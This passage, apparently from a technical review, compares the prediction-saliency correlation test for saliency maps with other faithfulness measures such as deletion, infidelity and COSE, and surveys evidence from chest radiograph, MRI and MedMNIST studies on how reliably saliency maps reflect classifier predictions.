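Nobody appears to have published a PSC for a network trained with any of these remedies. Bhusal and colleagues and Mehrpanah and colleagues choose their own measures, and both focus on keeping the map steady. Neither study tests whether the map changes when an alteration flips the prediction.

SmoothGrad provides the nearest evidence because it smooths the map in much the same way as softplus functions do. On both of Zhang and colleagues' chest radiograph networks, SmoothGrad's PSC was lower than vanilla backpropagation's in the sensitivity test and slightly higher in the robustness test. Most of these differences could be due to chance, but they don't suggest that smoothing makes a map follow the prediction more closely.

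## How does it compare with other tests of faithfulness?

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) found 362 publications that proposed a measure, or a variant of one, for evaluating explanations such as saliency maps, and sorted them into 41 groups. The table compares PSC with the best-known tests of faithfulness and with the two measures most similar to it, relative output stability and COSE.

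| Test | What changes | What it compares | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSC | The image, slightly | Change in the map and change in the prediction, across images | Correlation of 1 |
| Weight randomisation | The network's weights | The map before and after | Little similarity |
| Deletion | Pixels removed, most salient first | The output before and after | Output falls fast |
| Insertion | Pixels restored, most salient first | The output before and after | Output rises fast |
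| Faithfulness correlation, sensitivity-n | Pixels removed singly or in groups | Saliency of the removed pixels and fall in the output | Correlation of 1 |
| Infidelity | The image, by random amounts | Output change implied by the map and actual output change | Error of 0 |
| Relative output stability | The image, slightly | Change in the map divided by change in the output | Low ratio |
| COSE | The image, or the stage of training | Similarity of maps when the prediction stays and when it changes | 100% |

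### Changing the network

Weight randomisation tests whether a saliency map changes when the network changes but the image stays the same. An evaluator computes a map, replaces some or all of the network's learned weights with random numbers, and computes the map again. Adebayo and colleagues, who introduced the test in 2018, reasoned that a map that looks the same after randomisation cannot reflect what the original network had learned.

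The test detects gross failures. A patch painted over the left lung and an edge detector both fail it. Some established methods fail too. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Li and Kalpathy-Cramer, 2020) reports that five of eight methods failed on one radiology dataset and two of eight failed on another.

Passing the randomization test is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the map depends on the weights, not that it depends on them in the right way or follows the prediction from one image to the next. Daroya and colleagues also question whether anyone can reliably predict how scrambling part of a network should change an explanation.

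Dembinsky and colleagues describe the reverse of this test, which Kindermans and colleagues published in 2019. It adds a constant to every input and adjusts the network's first layer to cancel the addition, so all later computations and the output stay the same. Any change in the map is then an error. Vanilla backpropagation passes because the gradient is unaffected, but vanilla backpropagation times image fails because it multiplies that gradient by the shifted pixel values.

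### Removing pixels

The deletion test checks whether the highlighted pixels affect the output. The evaluator removes pixels in order of saliency, highest first, usually by setting them to black or an average colour, and records the output after each step. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order.

A common summary of the deletion curve is the area over the perturbation curve, which Tomsett and colleagues write as

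$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right) \right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals, $L$ is the number of removals, and the angle brackets mean an average over all images. Suppose a probability of 0.7 drops to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 over three removals. The drops from the starting value are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, and the score is their sum, 1.4, divided by 4, or 0.35. If removing pixels in random order gives probabilities of 0.65, 0.6 and 0.5, the score is about 0.09.

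Deletion has two well-known problems. First, an image full of holes is unlike anything the network saw in training, so the output may fall because of the holes rather than the missing content. Retraining the network on images with holes avoids this, but the evaluator is then testing a different network. The second problem is redundancy. The earlier program scores each lung for pneumonia and reports the higher value. If the left lung scores 0.70 and the right 0.69, a map that highlights the left lung is correct, but deleting that lung lowers the output by only 0.01, so the map gets a poor score.

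Faithfulness correlation removes one pixel at a time. If $R_i$ is the saliency of pixel $i$ and $x_i$ is the image without that pixel, the score for one image is the Pearson correlation

$$F = \rho\big(R_i,\ f(x) - f(x_i)\big)$$

over the pixels. Removing one pixel from a large image rarely does much, so sensitivity-n removes random groups of $n$ pixels and correlates each group's total saliency with the fall in the output. Despite the name, it has little to do with a map's sensitivity in the sense used for PSC.

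Faithfulness correlation and PSC are both Pearson correlations. Faithfulness correlation is computed over the pixels of one image and uses the saliency values themselves, so it can detect when a map highlights the wrong place. PSC cannot detect this because it is computed over pairs of images, and the only information it uses from each pair of maps is how much they differ.

Infidelity treats the map as a forecast. For a random perturbation $I$, the map implies that subtracting $I$ from the image will lower the output by $I \cdot R$, and the score is the average squared error of that forecast:

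$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I \cdot R - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Doubling every value in the map leaves a correlation unchanged but makes the forecast inaccurate. The Taylor expansion that explained why maps and predictions don't always change together also shows that a gradient map's forecast error comes only from curvature. In a region where the network is nearly linear, a gradient map can therefore have an almost perfect infidelity score while hardly changing as the prediction changes, which PSC is meant to penalise.

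### Relative output stability

Relative output stability uses the same two ingredients as PSC, the change in the map and the change in the output, but divides one by the other. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, proposed it together with two similar ratios, which divide by the change in the input and by the change in the network's internal features. In simplified notation,

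$$\mathrm{ROS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\lVert (e_x - e_{x'}) / e_x \rVert}{\max\big(\lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert,\ \epsilon\big)}$$

where $e_x$ is the map, $h(x)$ is the network's raw scores, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The maximum is over slightly altered copies $x'$ that receive the same predicted class as the original. The numerator is a percentage change because saliency methods produce values on very different scales. Like the later steps of PSC, the ratio needs no access to the network's internals, although it does need raw scores, which a commercial product may not provide.

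Descriptions of the denominator vary. *From Movements to Metrics* (2024), a study of networks that recognise human activities from skeleton data, describes it as the change in the predicted probability. Using probabilities instead of raw scores can make the ratio much larger. When a raw score for a yes-or-no finding falls from 5 to 4, the probability falls only from 99.3% to 98.2%, so the ratio is nearly ninety times larger. When the probability is near 50%, it is only about four times larger.

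The worked examples from earlier sections show how a ratio and a correlation can lead to different conclusions. The last column gives a simplified relative output stability, which is the largest ratio of map change to prediction change, both in bits, over the five pairs.

| Map changes | PSC | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Method A plus 0.5 bits | 0.99 | 10.4 |
| Method A divided by 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.0005 |
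| Method B | −0.18 | 0.20 |

The ratio detects the map that jumps by at least half a bit every time, which PSC misses. But it gives method B a better score than method A, although B's changes have nothing to do with the prediction, and a patch that never moved would get a perfect score of zero. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) classes all three ratios as measures of stability, which is fair because they reward steadiness and cannot penalise a map for failing to move.

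Relative output stability considers only copies with the same predicted class, which narrows the test further. It would exclude the radiograph whose probability of atelectasis fell from 67.1% to 2%. It therefore tests much the same property as Zhang and colleagues' robustness test, but not the one their sensitivity test examines.

### COSE

COSE, short for consistency-sensitivity, covers both. Daroya and colleagues sort pairs of maps by whether the network gave the same class both times. Consistency, $C$, is the average SSIM over the pairs with the same class, and corresponds to robustness. Sensitivity, $S$, is the average of 1 − SSIM over the pairs with different classes. The score is their harmonic mean:

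$$\mathrm{COSE} = \frac{2CS}{C + S} \times 100\%$$

A harmonic mean is low whenever either part is low. If the images differ only in brightness or colour, a fixed patch has perfect consistency but no sensitivity, so it scores 0. A map of random noise, redrawn for each image, scores close to 0 because it has almost no consistency.

To make the pairs, Daroya and colleagues give each image one random everyday alteration, such as a change in blur, contrast, brightness or colour, or a shift, rotation or flip. They undo shifts, rotations and flips on the map before comparing, so a patch over the left lung lowers consistency if it stays in place when the image is flipped. They also save copies of the network during training. If an early copy and the finished network classify an image differently, their maps should differ too. COSE therefore serves some of the purpose of weight randomisation, but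 uses only networks that a developer would really produce.

The COSE experiments covered seven saliency methods and five sets of photographs, showing everyday objects, birds, flowers and land seen from satellites. They used four network designs, each with two kinds of pre-training, for a total of 40 combinations of network and dataset. Grad-CAM had the highest COSE in 26 of the 40, and its overall score was 64.7%. The next table averages the published scores over the five datasets. ResNet-50 and the newer ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, and Swin-T and ViT-B/16 are transformers.

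| Saliency method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | Swin-T | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 58.5% | 63.8% | 66.6% | 68.7% |
| BlurIG (integrated gradients from a blurred image) | 60.7% | 59.3% | 65.6% | 66.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 54.3% | 61.4% | 63.4% | 65.6% |
| LIME (a simple linear model fitted around the image) | 58.0% | 59.6% | 61.9% | 61.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 53.7% | 56.5% | 59.0% | 61.3% |
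| Guided IG (integrated gradients along an adaptive path) | 50.6% | 55.7% | 52.6% | 58.4% |
| Grad-CAM++ (Grad-CAM with second-order gradients) | 42.9% | 63.4% | 55.3% | 58.6% |

These scores are less impressive than they look, because a map whose changes are unrelated to the prediction can still score 50%. If the average SSIM is $s$ whether or not the class changes, then $C = s$, $S = 1 - s$, and COSE is $2s(1-s)$, which reaches 50% when $s$ is 0.5. The useful range therefore starts nearer to 50% than to 0, and most of the methods are only modestly above that.

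The table also qualifies two of Daroya and colleagues' conclusions. Transformers do better on average, but much of the gap comes from ResNet-50, and with Grad-CAM++, ConvNeXt beats both transformers on every dataset. Grad-CAM's poor results on birds also come mainly from ResNet-50, where it scores 44.0%. It scores between 60.6% and 64.8% on the other three networks, and on ViT-B/16 it is the best of the seven methods.

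COSE treats a prediction as either changed or unchanged. For a finding with a 50% threshold, a fall from 95% to 55% would count as no change, and a fall from 51% to 49% would count as a change. PSC handles such cases better because it uses the size of the prediction's change. COSE's advantage is that its score reflects how much the map changes, so a map that changes sharply every time scores lower on consistency.

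The published averages from the chest radiograph study give a rough COSE. When the predictions reversed, the SSIM was 0.76 to 0.88, so $S$ is between 0.12 and 0.24. When the predictions stayed the same, the SSIM was 0.32 to 0.54, so $C$ is in that range. COSE would then be between 17% and 33%. This is far below what maps can score when their changes are unrelated to the predictions, because Zhang and colleagues searched for images on which the maps would change when the prediction didn't, or stay similar when it reversed. The gap between these figures and those in the table reflects this choice of images at least as much as the difference between radiographs and photographs.

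Three methods appear in both studies. COSE ranks them in the order Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, and PSC gives the same order in the sensitivity test if its scores are averaged over the two networks. This agreement is mild support at best, since two random rankings of three methods would match one time in six.

### A striped map

A saliency method can get a perfect PSC without showing which part of the radiograph the network used. For example, a method could ignore the image and draw stripes. If the network gives atelectasis a probability $p$, the method assigns a saliency of $p$ to every pixel in the odd rows and $1 - p$ to every pixel in the even rows. The odd rows then hold a share $p$ of the total saliency, so the map change equals the prediction change for every pair of images, and PSC is exactly 1.

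The table compares this map with the gradient of a linear classifier's score, which describes the classifier exactly but is the same for every image.

| Test | Striped map | Exact gradient of a linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| PSC | 1, perfect | Undefined |
| Weight randomisation | Passes, because the probability changes | Passes |
| Deletion | No better than random order | Better than random order |
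| Faithfulness correlation | About 0 | Positive |
| Infidelity | Poor | 0, perfect |
| Relative output stability | Good | 0, perfect |
| COSE, when only brightness or colour changes | Near 100% if the network is confident | 0%, higher with copies from training |

The tests that remove pixels reject the stripes because they check whether the pixels the map highlights affect the network's output, while PSC accepts them because it checks only whether the map changes when the output does. COSE also accepts them when only brightness or colour changes, but a rotation would lower their score because the stripes do not turn with the image. No real method draws stripes, but a similar effect could contribute to a high PSC, for example if a method's maps became more concentrated as the predicted probability rose.

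### Do the measures agree?

Tomsett and colleagues found in 2019 that tests of the same property can disagree, which is more worrying than disagreement between tests of different properties. They scored four saliency methods and an edge detector on 10,000 small photographs, using one convolutional network, and ranked the five separately for each photograph. Krippendorff's alpha measures how well such rankings agree, and is 1 if every photograph gives the same ranking and 0 if the agreement is no better than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest alpha was 0.48, for deletion, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which was easy to rank. For faithfulness correlation, alpha never exceeded 0.18.

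The measures also agreed poorly with each other. The correlation between deletion scores and faithfulness correlation ranged from 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the saliency method. Tomsett and colleagues also ran deletion in reverse, removing the *least* salient pixels first, so a good map should produce only a small fall in the network's confidence. Scores from the two versions correlated positively, by up to 0.77, so a map that looked good on a photograph in one version tended to look bad on it in the other. This is probably because the network loses confidence easily on some photographs, whichever pixels are removed, so the score partly measures the photograph.

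Tomsett and colleagues present these results as an example of what can go wrong rather than a general law, since they come from one network and one dataset. Later work suggests the problem persists. Poolpol (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, found on breast MRI that which of the two strongest methods ranked higher depended on how the evaluation was designed.

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) scored Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LIME on seven mathematical measures, using a ResNet-50 trained on everyday photographs. They also showed the maps to 166 participants, nearly all with degrees in information or communication technology. Each participant saw maps from one method for 12 object classes. For each class, they estimated how often the network was right and predicted which of six further images it would classify correctly.

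| Method | Measures on which it was best | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 2 of 7 | 18.1 points | 37% |
| Guided backpropagation | 4 of 7 | 20.3 points | 39% |
| LIME | 1 of 7 | 21.3 points | 40% |

Guided backpropagation scored best overall on the mathematical measures, but Grad-CAM helped people most. Grad-CAM's lead over guided backpropagation in picking images could be due to chance, and trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. The measures of faithfulness also gave conflicting results, with guided backpropagation first on deletion and last on insertion. Its best overall score is odd because Selvaraju and colleagues found that its maps for "cat" and "dog" are nearly identical. None of the seven measures directly tests whether a map changes with the class it is supposed to explain.

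In the Grad-CAM and LIME groups, participants were better at judging the network's accuracy for classes whose maps were less robust to small changes in the image. This does not show that unstable maps help people, because a few unusual classes could have produced the association. The measures varied over only 12 classes, and the analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between classes.

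### Where the 2026 review places PSC

Dembinsky and colleagues sort their 41 groups by which of seven qualities each one measures. The two relevant here are *fidelity*, which means that the explanation reflects the model's true reasoning, and *continuity*, which means that similar cases get similar explanations. They place weight randomisation, deletion, faithfulness correlation and infidelity under fidelity, and relative output stability under continuity.

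Tests like PSC belong to a group that the review calls "adversarial input resilience". In this group, the review describes attacks that change the explanation while the prediction stays fixed, and attacks that change the prediction while the explanation stays similar. Zhang and colleagues' two searches match these exactly. The review lists ten references for the group and files it under continuity alone.

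That fits the robustness test but not the sensitivity test. A map that stays the same when the prediction reverses fails to reflect what the network computed, but it still follows the rule that similar cases should get similar explanations, because the two images look alike. Dembinsky and colleagues place weight randomisation under fidelity for nearly the same reason, which is that a map that stays the same when the weights are scrambled is probably generic. By that reasoning, the sensitivity half of PSC belongs under fidelity too.

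The review cites neither PSC nor COSE, possibly because of how it searched for papers. Dembinsky and colleagues started mostly from existing surveys and followed their references backwards, without looking for later papers that cited the ones they had found. This method could easily miss a measure published in a radiology journal. Timing does not explain the omission, because the last database search was in January 2025, more than a year after the PSC paper came out. PSC's absence is not a judgement on its quality, but it does suggest that PSC had not become a standard test outside medical imaging.

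The review did not test the measures against each other, and it found that few have a clear threshold for a good explanation. Zhang and colleagues propose one for PSC, a correlation above 0.5, but the striped map would easily pass and the exact gradient of a linear classifier would fail.

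## Where has it been applied, and what have related checks found in clinical imaging?

Nobody outside the group that proposed PSC appears to have published PSC scores on new clinical images, whether in mammography, CT, retinal imaging, ultrasound, pathology or dermatology. A few uses may exist, since a single PSC value in a larger paper would be easy to miss, but PSC has not become a routine check.

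The latest record of prediction-saliency correlation (PSC) is the Radiological Society of North America's catalogue entry, dated 30 November 2025. It lists the same six authors and describes the same experiments as the journal paper, so it adds no data. Zhang and colleagues recommend using PSC to validate saliency methods before anyone relies on them to interpret medical AI. They name researchers as the intended users and list decision support as out of scope.

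Some researchers cite the work without computing the score. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues cite the journal paper as one of four references for the claim that saliency maps are often noisy or anatomically incoherent, but give the wrong authors and volume. Repetto and colleagues describe a study by "Zhang et al.", probably an earlier version of the PSC work, as the closest to their own. They criticise it for altering the prediction along with the map. If they mean the PSC work, they overlook its robustness test, which holds the prediction steady.

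In some areas of clinical imaging, few studies formally check their explanations. Of the 75 studies reviewed in *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2024), 62 did not evaluate the robustness of their explanations. Only four of the 32 studies reviewed in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* measured the quality of their maps numerically. Existing checks test properties related to the one PSC measures, and some cover modalities and networks that the PSC study did not.

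### Maps compared with outlines of disease

Many researchers check how well a saliency map overlaps the area a radiologist marked. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, did this for eight saliency methods, including six of the seven in the PSC study. Their test sets had 1,068 radiographs for pneumothorax (246 positive) and 1,486 for pneumonia (601 positive). They treated each pixel's saliency as a prediction of whether the pixel lay inside the marked area, and scored these predictions by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

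Among the saliency methods, XRAI scored highest, with 0.224 for pneumothorax and 0.519 for pneumonia, and a smoothed version of integrated gradients scored lowest, with 0.024 and 0.160. Networks trained specifically to locate the disease scored 0.404 and 0.596.

They also averaged all the marked areas in the training and validation sets and used the result, which involved no classifier, as the map for every patient. This map scored 0.142 for pneumothorax and 0.465 for pneumonia, and XRAI was the only saliency method that did significantly better on either dataset. Like the patch painted over the left lung, the average map doesn't change with the model's prediction, yet it located pneumonia better than seven of the eight saliency methods. Overlap with an outline therefore can't show that a map follows a prediction.

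Overlap also cannot show that the network used the diseased area to make its prediction. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) discusses a public set of brain tumour MRI scans in which a network can classify the tumour from information outside it. A saliency map that covers the tumour might therefore look right but misrepresent what the network used. The paper recommends reporting overlap and faithfulness separately, though its evidence comes from only one dataset, one network and one saliency method.

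One way around the problem is to give the network a task whose answer depends on a known part of the image. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) built such tasks on about 45,000 structural brain MRI scans in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, and reported "systematic failures of common tools" in the paper's full title. This approach comes closer to the true test of faithfulness that Tomsett and colleagues considered out of reach for complex networks. However, it tests whether a map highlights the right part of the image, not whether the map changes when the model's output does, which is what PSC measures.

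### Confidence and map accuracy

CheXlocalize is a set of radiologists' outlines for ten findings on chest radiographs from CheXpert, the collection that the PSC study also used. The study that introduced it compared seven saliency methods with a second group of radiologists. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but its average overlap with the reference outlines across the findings was 24% lower than the second group's. The gap was widest for small findings and those with complicated shapes.

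The team then tested whether Grad-CAM's maps were more accurate when the network was more confident. Over 2,365 cases, the rank correlation between the predicted probability and the overlap was 0.285. For pleural effusion alone it was 0.690.

This correlation compares different patients and uses the probability itself, whereas PSC compares two versions of the same radiograph and uses the change in probability. It also needs outlines, so it measures whether confident predictions come with plausible maps. A network could score well on it even if its map stayed in place when a small alteration to the radiograph reversed the prediction.

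Part of the 0.285 also comes from the method, because the team blanked the map whenever the probability fell below a threshold. A low probability therefore often meant an overlap of zero, whatever the original map looked like. In a second analysis, without blanking and only in patients who had the finding, the team checked whether the brightest point of the map fell inside the outline. It was more likely to do so at higher confidence for only four of the ten findings.

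*CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* reports a similar figure for a network that outlines lesions on MRI. Over 47 patients, the share of saliency inside the lesion had a rank correlation of 0.405 with the accuracy of the network's outline. With so few patients, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.62. As with CheXpert, the correlation indicates which patients' maps are likely to look right, but it doesn't measure how a map responds when the output for one patient changes.

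### Maps that accompany wrong predictions

In *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) tested whether wrong predictions come with strange-looking saliency maps, as a radiologist might hope. Their data came from VinDr-CXR, a public collection of chest radiographs on which several radiologists independently drew boxes around 14 findings. They used boxes that at least two of three readers agreed on.

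They examined 1,528 integrated-gradients maps from three networks: DenseNet-121, which was also in the PSC study; ConvNeXtV2-Tiny, a newer convolutional network; and Swin-B, a transformer they adapted to radiographs by training a small number of added weights.

Even when the prediction was correct, the highest average share of saliency inside the boxes was only 15.3%. A low share is unsurprising because integrated gradients spreads fine speckle over the whole image. The boxes are also only a coarse guide to where disease lies.

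In some of the audited errors, the network predicted a finding that the patient did not have, on a radiograph that showed a different abnormality. The maps for these false positives put more saliency inside the boxes than chance would predict, by 9.8% overall ($p \approx 7 \times 10^{-16}$). So the maps tended to highlight real disease even though the predicted label was wrong. A hospital team checking the software before installation could easily mistake such a map for evidence that the prediction was right.

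These maps may still be faithful. The network could have detected the abnormality but mislabeled it, in which case the map correctly highlights the area that led to the wrong prediction. Without a second version of each radiograph, nobody can tell whether the map would have changed if the network had given the correct answer. The audit does show that a wrong prediction on an unaltered radiograph can come with a reassuring map. The PSC study had shown this only for images designed to produce it.

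Zain and colleagues also labeled each missed finding "attentive" if the saliency covered it and "blind" otherwise. For Swin-B, 51.4% of the misses were attentive, including every missed case of cardiomegaly. The cardiomegaly result is hard to interpret because a faithful map could highlight the heart whether or not the network classifies it as enlarged.

They also ran a weight-randomisation check. The correlation between maps from before and after randomisation was 0.512 for DenseNet-121 (a marginal fail), 0.263 for ConvNeXtV2-Tiny and −0.164 for Swin-B. Arun and colleagues, using another convolutional network, had found that integrated gradients failed a similar check on both of their datasets, perhaps because multiplying by pixel values leaves some of the image visible in the map.

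The audit included explanations only for the finding to which each network gave the highest probability. This excluded pneumothorax and two of the five findings in the PSC study, consolidation and atelectasis.

### Maps from networks trained twice

Two copies of a network trained on the same data from different random starting weights usually classify about equally well, but their saliency maps can look quite different. Arun and colleagues compared maps from two such copies of InceptionV3, a convolutional network, using the structural similarity index (SSIM). For pneumothorax, the average SSIM ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI. For pneumonia, it ranged from 0.270 to 0.836 for the same two methods. When they compared InceptionV3 with DenseNet-121, XRAI's scores fell to 0.487 for pneumothorax and 0.754 for pneumonia.

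In *Understanding the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Biomarker Research*, Shi, Wang and colleagues report the same problem for three-dimensional scans. Maps from retrained networks could give different, even mutually exclusive, information about the anatomy, and none of the methods they selected was strongly robust to retraining.

Saliency maps averaged over many patients are steadier than individual maps. *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* found three studies that trained the same kind of network on different datasets and compared the group-level maps. All three concluded that the maps were stable. In one, the maps from two sets of structural MRI scans had a correlation of 0.59. Group averages can help researchers learn which brain regions matter in a disease, but they are little help to a radiologist with one scan because averaging removes the differences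 between individual maps.

*Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance*, a 2026 study in *Medical Image Analysis*, bases a quality score on this kind of stability. It compares seven measures of explanation quality on eight saliency methods, using structural brain MRI from two large collections, UK Biobank and ADNI. The study recommends a measure it calls "robustness", meaning that a saliency method gives similar maps for networks trained from different random starting weights. The word has a different meaning in PSC.

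The study first checked the seven measures against three kinds of clinical evidence:

- voxel-based morphometry, which compares the local volume of brain tissue between groups of people
- associations with the volumes of whole brain regions
- radiologists' assessments of the maps

Many widely used measures barely correlated with any of these, and several reflected the network's architecture more than the quality of the explanation. Stability across retraining was the only measure that did well throughout, and it took fairly little compute.

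This is useful evidence about which methods produce clinically plausible maps, but much weaker evidence about faithfulness, because a method that ignored the network would give identical maps for every copy of the network and get a perfect score. Results from Arun and colleagues suggest that this is a problem in practice. XRAI was the most repeatable of their eight methods on both datasets, yet it failed weight randomisation on both. Its maps may have stayed the same partly because they depend too little on what the network learned.

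The score can also penalise a faithful method, because accurate maps should differ if two copies of a network rely on different signs of the same disease. A defender of the measure could reply that a hospital would prefer explanations that stay consistent after a software update, and that the eight established methods all depend on the network to some extent. But the calculation does not use the network's prediction for a given image, so a method with a high score could have any PSC.

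### Skin, retina and chest under small alterations

Repetto and colleagues' check is the closest to PSC, because it alters the image and measures how much the saliency map changes. They tested four convolutional networks and four transformers on photographs of skin lesions, optical coherence tomography scans of the retina, and chest radiographs of children, all from MedMNIST, a public collection of standardised medical datasets.

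Their first experiment is a version of the robustness test. For 100 images per method, they searched for pixel changes that would lower the saliency scores of the most salient pixels without changing the predicted class. Each pixel could change by at most 2 grey levels out of 255. The table gives the SSIM between the original and new maps, averaged over the four networks of each type. LibraGrad and AttnLRP are saliency methods designed for transformers.

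| Method | Networks | Skin | Retina | Chest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla backpropagation | Convolutional | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Convolutional | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| SmoothGrad | Convolutional | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| LibraGrad | Transformer | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| AttnLRP | Transformer | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.74 |

The choice of saliency method makes much more difference than the kind of image. Vanilla backpropagation is unstable and SmoothGrad is fairly stable on all three kinds. Transformer maps can be unstable too, since LibraGrad's changed about as much as Grad-CAM++'s. No method was tested on both types of network, so the results can't show whether transformers themselves make maps more stable.

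SmoothGrad's result seems to conflict with the PSC study, in which Zhang and colleagues moved its maps close to a target square. But the attacks had different aims and possibly different strengths. Repetto and colleagues tried only to dim the brightest pixels, and they tightly limited how much each pixel could change. As they relaxed that limit, the maps drifted further from the originals. SmoothGrad may therefore resist a weak attack but not a stronger one.

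In their second experiment, they corrupted the images in ways that happen by accident, by reducing the contrast, compressing the files as JPEGs, or adding speckle noise. The PSC study did not include such alterations. One of their similarity measures is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two maps after a light blur, so subtracting it from 1 gives nearly the same map change that PSC uses.

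The next table shows this map change for skin lesions and the networks' accuracy, both averaged over the four networks of each type. On clean images, average accuracy was 92% for the convolutional networks and 93% for the transformers.

| | Lower contrast | JPEG compression | Speckle noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Convolutional networks: accuracy** | 91% | 77% | 74% |
| Map change, Grad-CAM | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
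| Map change, Grad-CAM++ | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Map change, SmoothGrad | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| **Transformers: accuracy** | 92% | 76% | 75% |
| Map change, AttnLRP | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Map change, LibraGrad | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

For four of the five methods, the maps changed much more under the two corruptions that lowered accuracy than under the one that did not. At the level of whole test sets, that is the pattern a high PSC would reflect. The exception was SmoothGrad, whose maps changed about as much when accuracy hardly moved (0.31) as when it fell by 15 points (0.30). Repetto and colleagues still consider SmoothGrad the most robust method overall for convolutional networks, mainly because of its scores on other measures of similarity.

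The evidence for Grad-CAM and the transformer methods is encouraging but limited, because three corruptions give only three data points. JPEG compression and speckle noise may simply have altered the images more than the third corruption did, which would change the maps and the predictions together even if neither depended on the other. Testing this would require checking, image by image, whether the maps that changed most belonged to the predictions that changed most. Repetto and colleagues did not report that correlation, although their experiment produces both quantities and their code is public.

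### Ten datasets and newer architectures

The benchmark by Kowsar and colleagues covers more kinds of image than any other check described here. They scored 11 saliency methods on ten MedMNIST datasets, grouped into CT, eye imaging, microscopy, skin and ultrasound. They left out the two chest radiograph datasets because the networks' predictions or the measurements were unreliable, so the benchmark has no images in common with the PSC study.

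They used three kinds of network: ResNet-50, a vision transformer (ViT-Base) and CLIP, which was originally trained to match images with captions. For each combination, they ranked the methods on six measures and averaged the ranks. Lower is better, and a method that did no better than the rest would average 6. The table shows the best method in each group.

| Images | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
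|---|---|---|---|
| CT | Vanilla backpropagation and BlurIG (4.83) | Grad-CAM (4.00) | Grad-CAM (4.22) |
| Eye | SmoothGrad (2.33) | Grad-CAM (2.67) | Integrated gradients (4.08) |
| Microscopy | Vanilla backpropagation and SmoothGrad (4.17) | Grad-CAM (3.06) | Occlusion (4.44) |
| Skin | Guided backpropagation (4.17) | Guided backpropagation (3.83) | Occlusion (2.83) |
| Ultrasound | Vanilla backpropagation (3.83) | Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad (3.67) | Occlusion (4.00) |

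Occlusion covers one small square of the image at a time and records how far the output falls, so it needs no gradients. Kowsar and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere and that developers should test their chosen method on the network and type of image they will use. For example, SmoothGrad ranked first overall on ResNet-50 but second to last on ViT-Base.

The general conclusion is more secure than the findings about which method is best, because the supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* ranks the methods differently from the main table. The supplement puts occlusion first for ResNet-50 on ultrasound, with 3.83, and gives vanilla backpropagation 5.50. Its figures would make integrated gradients with SmoothGrad the best method on CT. Grad-CAM is the worst method on CT with ResNet-50 in both versions, so that result is more secure.

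The rankings have other weaknesses. On one retinal dataset and one microscopy dataset, ResNet-50 put nearly every image into a single class, so a saliency map has little to explain. Two of the six measures have identical values throughout the ResNet-50 tables, so the average counts the same result twice. The ultrasound group contains only one dataset, with 156 test images. For the medical images, the supplement lists MedViT, a transformer designed for medical use, instead of the standard ViT-Base.

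Only one of the six measures tracks how a map changes. Kowsar and colleagues call it "sensitivity" and calculate it as the largest change in the map after a small perturbation, with lower scores being better. In PSC's terms it measures robustness and, like relative output stability, it gives the best score to a map that never changes. On ResNet-50, occlusion scored exactly zero on most of the datasets, which they attribute to its deterministic procedure. But a deterministic procedure guarantees the same map only for the same image. A change of exactly zero between two different images suggests that something in the calculation hid the difference, especially since occlusion had the worst score of all 11 methods on two of the CT datasets.

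They also scored only images that the network had classified correctly. This avoids explaining the output of a network that is guessing, but it excludes the cases in which a radiologist most needs a warning. The benchmark therefore shows that the ranking of saliency methods changes with the network and the type of image, but it can't show whether any of the maps follow a changing prediction.

A transformer divides an image into patches, and an evaluator can make it ignore some of them by masking its attention. Poolpol argues that deletion tests on vision transformers should work this way instead of painting over pixels, and notes that medical imaging researchers seldom do this. Some apparent differences between transformers and convolutional networks may therefore come from the test method. Daroya and colleagues found that saliency maps follow predictions better on transformers, but they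 used ordinary photographs, and none of the medical studies here repeats their comparison.

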